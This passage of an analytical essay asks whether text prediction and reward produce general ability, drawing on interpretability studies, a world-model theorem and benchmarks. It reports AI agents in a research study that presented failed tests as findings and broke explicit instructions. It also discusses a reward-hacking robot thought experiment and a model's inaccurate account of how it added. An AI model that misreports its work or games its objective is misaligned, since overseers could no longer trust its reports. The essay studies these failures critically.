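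The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the claim about robustness. It isn't true by definition that hunger and cleanliness demand similar abilities, because someone could find a rich environment in which two rewards led to very different ones. Roitblat's complaint that the hypothesis only explains things after the fact is harder to answer. A defender can say that a crow is clever because its environment demanded cleverness, and that a clam isn't because its environment didn't. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. To predict where intelligence will evolve, the hypothesis would need a way to tell in advance which environments demand it. Silver and colleagues set that question aside because they consider the choice of objective more profound.

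Glukhov mainly objects that reward is an incomplete account of intelligence. Silver and colleagues write that a robot which maximises cleanliness must have the abilities on their list. Glukhov answers that the robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, people would have to tell the robot what not to do, and check those rules again whenever the family got a parakeet or had a baby.

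This shows that a single reward is a poor way to specify what people want, but a robot that could overpower a whole family would still be very capable. A better counterexample is a robot that locks everyone out of the kitchen. The room would stay clean, and the robot would never need to understand a conversation. So a reward demands an ability only if there is no easier way to earn it. Silver and colleagues are relying on rich environments to rule out the easier ways, which is plausible for a squirrel that has to protect its food from thieves but less plausible for a robot that can lock the kitchen door.

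Roitblat's other objection in TechTalks is that rewards select among alternatives but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. The Price equation has the same limit, since selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary. In reinforcement learning, an agent that never completes a task can't learn from the reward for completing it. Starting from a pretrained model avoids this problem, as Patel suggested to Sutton, because the model gets some answers right from the beginning. But then the pretraining text is supplying the alternatives, so reward by itself was not enough.

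### What it takes to predict a product

Silver and colleagues don't think prediction is enough either. They argue that it gives a system no principle for choosing actions, and that recorded data may lack what the system needs. For example, they say that even a huge set of observations of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. But predicting text can require much more than the objective states, as a line of arithmetic shows.

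Suppose the training text includes "347 × 28 = 9716". A model that predicts a four-digit answer, but gives all ten digits equal probability at each place, has a loss of log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits per digit, or about 13.3 bits in total. A model that multiplies, and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, has a total loss of about 0.06 bits. The loss has no term for multiplication, but on products new to the model, the loss will stay well above zero until the model has some procedure that gives the same results as multiplying.

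Some partial methods take less computation. The answer must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56, and it probably begins with 9 because 350 × 28 is 9,800. Each shortcut saves up to 3.3 bits, and the middle two digits, which depend on adding and carrying, account for the other 6.6. Gradient descent therefore benefits somewhat from partial progress, much as Avida's populations did when simpler logic operations also earned rewards.

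The same reasoning applies wherever something other than chance determines what comes next. A model can reliably predict the total on an invoice for 347 chairs at £28 each only if it works out which numbers to multiply and reproduces the calculation that produced the total.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are recording cases of a new disease that they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to write down what they see, but a model trained on their notes has to predict the fever before reading about it. The post argues that, as its predictions improve, the model eventually builds a theory of the disease.

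A model could learn that bat farmers with coughs tend to develop fevers even if it represented nothing about the cause. A theory of the cause would become useful once the cases were so varied that simple associations gave poor predictions, for instance if some patients had taken a drug that suppressed the cough but not the infection.

### Why rare gains come late

An ability that saves many bits on one kind of text can have almost no effect on the average loss if that text is rare. Suppose products like this one appear once in every million tokens. Learning to multiply then saves 13.3 bits per million tokens, which lowers an average loss of 3 bits per token to about 2.999987. A punctuation rule that saved a tenth of a bit at one token in twenty would lower the average by 0.005 bits, nearly 400 times as much.

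At each step, gradient descent combines the effects of all the tokens in a batch. Early in training, changes that help with common patterns dominate. Once the model has learned most of those, rare patterns make up more of the remaining improvement, and the model begins to learn them. Developers can weaken this tendency. Adam's rescaling of steps can give rare patterns more influence, and adding arithmetic to the training data makes it less rare.

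The same numbers show why average loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Two models could have the same loss of 2.999987 bits, one because it had learned to multiply and the other because it had memorised the names of some minor footballers.

### Different mechanisms with the same loss

There are 81,000 problems that multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit number. If 1,000 of them appear in the training text, a model could store the answers or learn a general procedure. Both would bring the training loss on those answers close to zero, but only the procedure would work for the other 80,000 problems. A faulty procedure with a list of memorised exceptions would fit the training text equally well.

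Sutton made this kind of objection in the interview with Patel. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but if there are several, nothing in the algorithm makes it choose one that generalises well. When a deep-learning system does generalise, he credited the researchers, who tried different things until something worked. He also pointed out that training a network on new material often damages what it had already learned. This is generalisation in the sense that training on one thing changes behaviour on another, but the change is harmful.

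Patel replied that language models had gone from failing at basic maths to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what was in these models' training data, so it is hard to tell whether their solutions came from it. He also argued that if only one mechanism can solve a whole class of problems, finding it doesn't count as generalisation, because the model had no alternative.

As the training problems become more numerous and varied, storing their answers takes up more of the network's limited capacity, and fewer faulty procedures can solve them all. Varied data can therefore push a network towards a general mechanism even if, as Sutton says, nothing in the algorithm favours one. Whether generalisation comes from the algorithm or from researchers also matters little to the argument from evolution, because researchers can keep choosing designs that generalise.

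Because of this objection, however, we can't infer from a model's low loss that it has a general mechanism, even though such a mechanism would give it a low loss.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A theorem avoids this difficulty by starting from what an agent can do instead of how well it scored in training. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including the results of actions. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

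*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that the term is still ambiguous and that researchers also use it for video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, it has an exact meaning. A world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three. The proof makes these assumptions:

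- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- Every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions.
- The agent has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A simple goal is to bring about some state, either immediately or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these, or alternatives, such as "fix the machine or fetch an engineer". The depth, n, is the largest number of steps in any such sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. When an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, somebody who only watches its choices can estimate every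 P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.079. With n = 1,001, this limit falls to 0.025. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then closes again. Before its next 20 pushes, the robot presses one of two buttons. If it presses A, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses B, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 5, a competent robot presses B, since the door will almost certainly open more than five times. When k is 18, it presses A. A robot that always makes the better bet switches from B to A when k reaches 14, which is 70% of 20, so its choices reveal the door's probability of opening even though the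 robot may never state it.

The proof requires only n goals of this kind, but an accurate world model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment. This is the closest thing to a mathematical version of the main reply. An agent that learns to do a small set of simple tasks well may have to acquire knowledge that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on.

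Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the standard. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely on some goals. The formula guarantees nothing in that case, but they still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

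### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem allows some large gaps in an agent's knowledge. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.016 when n = 101 and δ = 0.2, so the agent could behave as if the event were impossible. An agent whose goals all succeed or fail on the next step needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even a rough one from its choices.

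The word "contain" is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem shows that an agent's choices encode the probabilities, but not that the agent plans with them or represents them in any particular way. Older *good regulator* theorems have a similar problem. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, a claim that *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats as the classic ancestor of the new theorem. Richens and colleagues object that the old result would count a regulator as a model even if it took the same action in every state. Their own theorem requires accurate information about what each action leads to.

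Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. For these agents, his proof requires a failure rate below one-half, because an agent could otherwise choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also showed that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

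Oddly, his extension of the theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After its first choice, it can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by moving at random. Stating goals in terms of what the agent observes removes this oddity, but then the agent no longer has to know the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open how much it would have to know.

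Another difficulty is that no real agent is good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) distinguishes general agents from universal ones, and proves that if an agent does well on the goals that involve a particular part of the environment, its model of that part must be accurate. This result fits language models better, since their abilities are uneven and it allows them to be ignorant of the parts where they perform badly.

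Richens and colleagues think their result may also bear on evolution. The goals in their proof are simple either-or tasks for a single agent. If an animal had to succeed at such tasks the first time, perhaps because failure meant death, it would need a world model. This would be true even without the special pressures, such as uncertain resources or complicated social lives, that several theories use to explain advanced cognition.

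Death's role is then to rule out learning by repeated attempts. Developers can impose the same restriction by scoring only a system's first attempt at each new task. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a world in which the agent can die, because a dead agent can't reach any other state.

The theorem proves that a competent agent must have knowledge, but the main reply to the argument from evolution depends on showing that an objective can produce competence. The theorem doesn't show that reward or text prediction will produce a capable agent. If anything, it shows how much there is to learn, since Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to pretraining, where the model predicts text and has no goals to achieve. It comes closer to applying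 after reinforcement learning on long tasks, although the world in which people use these models is neither finite in any practical sense nor fully visible.

### Which level is a next-token predictor?

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the common dismissal of language models as "just next-token predictors" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped the human genome, which provides algorithms for learning during life. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is *predictive coding*. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and changes its connections to reduce its errors. Someone who meets a tiger can predict what they will see next only if they know that tigers pounce, so learning to predict builds knowledge about tigers.

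| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | Companies, seeking profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it then does with a sum | Works through the steps | Works through the steps |
| What carries this out | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers in the network |

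Someone multiplying two numbers isn't thinking about reproduction or predicting sensations, even if they learned arithmetic by predicting what the teacher would say after "three plus three is". Alexander argues that when a model has learned to multiply, its computation likewise need not be about tokens. He cites research finding that Anthropic's model Claude places line breaks through a process that involves rotating spiral-shaped patterns, rather than by looking up how often a line break follows a given word.

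To sum up his case, he compares calling a model just a next-token predictor to calling people just survival-and-reproduction machines. He admits that the analogy is slightly off because it mixes two levels. Evolution is the outer process that shaped the human learner, so it corresponds to the company that builds the model. Next-token prediction is how the model learns, and it corresponds to people's prediction of sensations. He keeps the evolutionary comparison because he thinks it is easier to explain to people who have never heard that brains work by prediction.

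The mix-up matters more here than in Alexander's essay, because the argument from evolution compares natural selection with training loss, the same mismatched pair. His corrected scheme agrees with Byrnes's, in which engineers correspond to evolution and training corresponds to a lifetime of learning. The questions about machine learning are then whether text is a good substitute for sensations and whether engineers have built a good enough learner.

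Alexander's corrected analogy depends on predictive coding being roughly the right theory of the brain. Sutton would accept part of it, since he told Patel that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and trial-and-error control. But his objections to pretraining make clear that he doesn't regard predicting people's words as the same kind of learning. Alexander says he has yet to answer the argument based on the difference between tokens and sensations.

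His main point doesn't depend on the theory, though. A procedure for multiplying gives the same answers whether a teacher, natural selection or gradient descent produced it. So saying that a model "only predicts tokens" doesn't settle whether it can multiply, reason or plan, because the same training objective can produce either a working procedure or a table of memorised answers.

### From possible to actual

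An objective can require an ability without producing it. In Avida, the logic operation EQU never evolved when it was the only operation rewarded, even though there was no easier way to earn the reward. It evolved only when simpler operations were rewarded too.

Glukhov makes a similar point about error correction. Eyes and other senses reduce errors by sending overlapping versions of a signal through many cells, and each extra cell helps a little. Engineers found a far more efficient method, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can detect and repair mistakes. Glukhov says that no agent, however complex, could reinvent this method if it were trained on a single reward. He doesn't demonstrate this, and an agent able to learn mathematics might well manage it. But he is right that some good solutions can't be reached through a series of small improvements.

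These cases and Sutton's objection limit what the theory can establish. It shows that an objective can produce an ability without mentioning that ability or survival. But it can't show that next-token prediction or any particular reward will produce a given ability in practice, because that also depends on whether the data require the ability, whether an easier mechanism scores as well, and whether gradient descent can reach the ability with the network and computation available. Researchers have to answer these questions for particular systems by examining what trained models have learned.

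## What have language models learned beyond predicting text?

Board games are a good place to start, because researchers know exactly what situation lies behind the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs in many parts of the board, and a single move can change several of them.

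### A model that never saw the board

Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each record listed the squares where players had put their discs. The model received the squares as 60 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that B4 is next to C4, or that there was a board at all. For the main version, a program generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so the games contained no strategy to imitate.

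Training on Othello games reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorization can't explain this, because Othello has far too many possible games. Li and colleagues also removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. A model trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

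To find out what the model was doing instead, they used *probes*, small programs trained to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Here the probes had to identify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that could only take weighted sums of the activations was wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than its 27% error on an untrained network. A slightly more complicated probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares on the trained model but 25% on the untrained network, so its success depended on what the model had learned.

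A probe can find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and then let the model continue. If the model used the board information, it should predict the moves that were legal on the altered board, and it did. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), so the model can't have copied those predictions from games in its training data.

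The choice of training data made a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained the same network, with the same objective, on about 140,000 championship games, and it learned much less about the board. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. This model was trained on less than a hundredth as many games as the other, and expert play is probably less varied than random play.

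*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the model trained on random games and found that the simple kind of probe does work if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense because the model predicts both players' moves in turn and can then use the same rule for both. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

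These experiments show that predicting a sequence can produce a usable model of whatever generated it. They do not show how the network calculates the board. Many small rules, each covering a few squares, could produce an accurate board without anything resembling the general rule of Othello. The game is also a small world in Jaeger's sense, with 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no mistakes in the records. Text about people contains errors, lies and gaps, so a language model's picture of human affairs could be much less accurate and complete.

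### How Claude predicts line breaks

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which is often found in emails, source code and court rulings. A person can see when a line is running out of room, but the model receives only a list of integers, one for each token. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

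In one example, the lines had a limit of 50 characters and the current line had used 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicted a line break instead of the word. The researchers traced the calculation through the network:

1. Early layers estimate the count. They in effect multiply the number of tokens in the line by an average length of about four characters, and then correct for tokens that are unusually long or short.
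2. The model represents the estimate with ten overlapping *features*, patterns of activation that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. As the count rises, the activations move along a twisting curve in six dimensions.
3. Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head then responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the room left.
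4. Later layers compare the room left with the length of the word that the model would otherwise predict.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's activations. Removing the six-dimensional part made predictions much worse where a line break came next and had very little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

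A simple rule the researchers built from average activations captures most of the model's final decision about whether to break a line. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the rule ranks them correctly 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining errors come from the model itself, which can't always predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. They also cite research that sorted a small model's skills into clusters and found line breaks among the top 400, so this detailed account covers one skill out of hundreds.

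The count is rough, and probes read it with a typical error of about five characters. Still, a model that cannot count the r's in "strawberry", Karpathy's example, may keep a running count of characters, because that count helps predict a great deal of text and counting r's helps predict hardly any. The two tasks also need different information, since a token's length doesn't determine its spelling.

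*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the same skill through training in a small network of the type used for language models. The curve for counting characters formed just as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage later. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a self-published replication in larger models, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines.

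Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody could discover this mechanism by asking Claude about it, and compares the curves with patterns that neuroscientists have found in brain cells that track location. People can't describe those patterns by introspection either.

### How Claude adds

Anthropic's researchers found a similar gap between mechanism and explanation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum as roughly 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined the two results and predicted 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

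Training had therefore combined two partial methods, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit, into a procedure that gives correct sums. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a table of astronomical observations where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. Memorising sums written with plus signs would not have helped the model there.

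### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Claude appears to plan rhymes in advance, even though the training loss scores one token at a time. Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that it wrote them without looking ahead. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". When they inserted features for an unrelated word such as "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

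Pretraining can reward this kind of preparation. A poet who plans to end a line on "rabbit" chooses the middle words to lead there, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will also predict those words better.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "sick" and words that rhyme with "pain", they calculated the average difference in activations and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. The poems switched to the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed.

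Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle of a line were chosen to lead to its ending. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and gave the line to the model again without the first line. Every model still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. In another test, a question suggested an answer such as "elephant", and changing the intended answer could change whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it. They conclude that planning is a universal mechanism in language models.

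Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give reasons for a narrower conclusion. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the token that ends the first line, where Claude's "rabbit" features had appeared. They then replaced those activations with activations from a poem that used a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the large Qwen and Llama models almost never did. Those models did switch readily when the researchers replaced the activations at the rhyming word instead.

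Those models probably look back at the rhyming word as they write, without storing a decision at the end of the line. Maar and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they intervened at whichever position worked best in each model, which could be the rhyming word. Preparing for a rhyme seems widespread, but choosing a word before starting the line, as Claude appears to have done, may be unusual. Ma and Rui also found that in general text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so there is no sign that models routinely plan that far.

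### What comes from pretraining

Claude 3.5 Haiku went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so its abilities can't all count as results of predicting text. Some abilities do appear after pretraining alone, and the most important is *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Suppose the text reads:

2 → 7, 5 → 16, 10 → 31, 4 →

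Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input. Given the text "1 → 4, 2 → 7, 3 → 10, 4 →", a capable model continues with 13, because each number on the right is three times the one on the left, plus one. The model's parameters don't change, so it loses what it learned once the text is gone. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do unfamiliar tasks from a handful of examples after pretraining alone.

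In-context learning lowers the training loss because a document tends to keep the same line width, date format and spelling of an invented name throughout. A model can't store these details for a document it has never seen, so it has to learn them from the earlier parts to predict the later parts well. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting the line breaks correctly by the third line at every width. They consider this a natural skill for a pretrained model and say that even tiny models have it, given enough text.

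In Ackley and Littman's simulation, selection over generations produced creatures that could learn during their lives. Gradient descent similarly trained language models to predict text and, as a side effect, made them able to learn quickly in context. This in-context learning partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from what happens to them, though what they learn this way is temporary.

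### What later training adds

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for producing something nobody has already written, such as a program that passes its tests. The model may run its code, read the error message and try again. This is closer to what people now use language models for than continuing a document.

Outsiders can rarely measure how much each stage of training contributes. In one small comparison, Maar and colleagues tested nearly all their models both before and after training to follow instructions. The later versions rhymed better, but the earlier ones also showed signs of preparing for a rhyme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the company's strongest released model to research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or mostly makes existing ones reliable. Either way,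 the results that follow are evidence about the combined stages, so they can't show that text prediction alone would have been enough.

### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Most of the problems are unpublished, and models are allowed to search the web and run code in Epoch's tests. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI reports as 98%.

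The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in many problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), the correction changed 135 problems and removed twelve across all tiers. Every model's score rose, probably because some correct answers were no longer marked wrong, but the rankings stayed much the same. Part of the increase since 2025 therefore comes from the corrections. But they can't account for most of a rise from 5% to 97.6%, especially as the score had already reached 38% on the old version.

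Sutton objects to this sort of evidence because nobody knows what was in the training data, but for FrontierMath this is partly known. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. With so few problems the difference could easily be chance, but we would expect the opposite if the model had memorised solutions. These figures are for an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, and they can't rule out that a similar argument appeared somewhere in the mathematical literature, which human mathematicians rely on too.

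FrontierMath measures the ability to answer precise questions whose answers can be checked. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, which the benchmark doesn't test.

### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. AI agents, which are models with tools and the ability to take many steps, then attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

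P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR gave only a lower limit because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When an agent completes nearly all of them, the results show that its horizon is long, but not how long. METR (2026) had also moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, between the two measurements, but when it re-estimated 14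 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

METR's 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the particular problem, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the rate varies between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

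The time horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI claims that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, leads in using computers and web browsers.

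These results refute the strict form of the breadth claim, because developers trained the models without any struggle to survive. The models can write verse, do well on mathematics problems that take specialists a long time, and repair software they have never seen. They also handle some unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of new games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model working out each game's mechanics and recording them as logical rules. Someone could still defend a weaker breadth claim by defining general ability to include physical skill, but the dispute is then about which abilities count. They could also argue that the breadth came from the people who wrote the text, but that gives up the idea that the system itself must face a struggle to survive.

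### Research without an answer key

Every test described so far has a way to check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do without one. The researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, agreed to share their research questions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credits for computing, and web access to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

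The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The papers did somewhat better on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4.

The logs show that the agents tested their ideas on small datasets, either hand-picked or artificial, and then presented the failures as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They finished with hours left and more than half of the money for the model unspent. They also broke explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

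The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, and over dozens of rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. Human reviewers later made many of the same complaints. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they responded by adding caveats to the text. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures.

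By contrast, agents have beaten human experts at narrower research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where an automatic score shows whether each change helped. METR has found the same pattern in software, where agents do much worse when people judge the whole work than when automated tests do. This fits Karpathy's view that models are strong where a computer can check the answer. The gap doesn't suggest that models need a struggle for survival, since human researchers usually learn to judge a research design from years of supervision and rejected papers.

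The study has limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, and they did not test GPT-6 Astra. They also had no human comparison group, and a good doctoral student given six days and an unfamiliar question might have been rejected too.

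A student who could do all the engineering, however, would probably not have stopped early with half the budget unspent while reviewers kept pointing out that the design was flawed. The agents combined expert programming with a beginner's sense of when work is finished. Their abilities were broad but combined in an unfamiliar way, much as the "different kind of mind" reading of the argument from evolution predicts.

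## Do language models depend on the intelligence already present in human text?

A defender of the argument from evolution can accept that language models have broad abilities and still deny that they refute the argument. People wrote the text that the models learn from, and natural selection shaped the people. On this view, developers have found a way to copy minds that selection for survival and reproduction had already produced, but nobody has yet shown that intelligence can arise without such selection.

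### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, gives a version of this view, though he offers it as practical advice rather than an objection. A large neural network starts with billions of random parameters, and trial and error can do very little with them. Animals don't face this problem because evolution has already prepared their brains. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it had to twitch its muscles at random and wait for a reward. Karpathy says engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they do have the internet. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a workable way to give a network a starting point for reinforcement learning. He calls the resulting systems ghosts because they are imperfect statistical copies of what people have written.

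In the October 2025 interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without first pretraining them on human text. The agents pressed keys at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so they learned almost nothing. Developers now start from language models when they train agents for this kind of work, and the resulting agents are far more competent. This suggests that the pretraining mattered, although computers and training methods also improved a great deal.

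Patel objected that evolution gives animals a method of learning, whereas pretraining gives models knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives models both knowledge and general procedures, such as those behind in-context learning. He thinks the knowledge may be a handicap, because models rely on it too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If they could do that, human text would be useful mainly as training material for developing those general procedures.

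### Sutton's forecast

Sutton agrees that language models copy people, and he expects this to hold them back. When Patel suggested that a system must build a model of the world to imitate so much text, Sutton answered that such a system only mimics people, who do have a model of the world. The Othello experiments count against the strong form of this claim. The network that learned the board best was trained on games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so it had no player's understanding to copy.

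Sutton's forecast comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that AI researchers often cite. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first and then stops helping. Methods that make better use of growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake those systems. In 1997, for example, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to write human understanding of chess into their programs. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

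He now thinks language models illustrate the lesson in two ways. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says they first succeeded by using enormous amounts of computation. But he adds that the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger than what people have stored there, so he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

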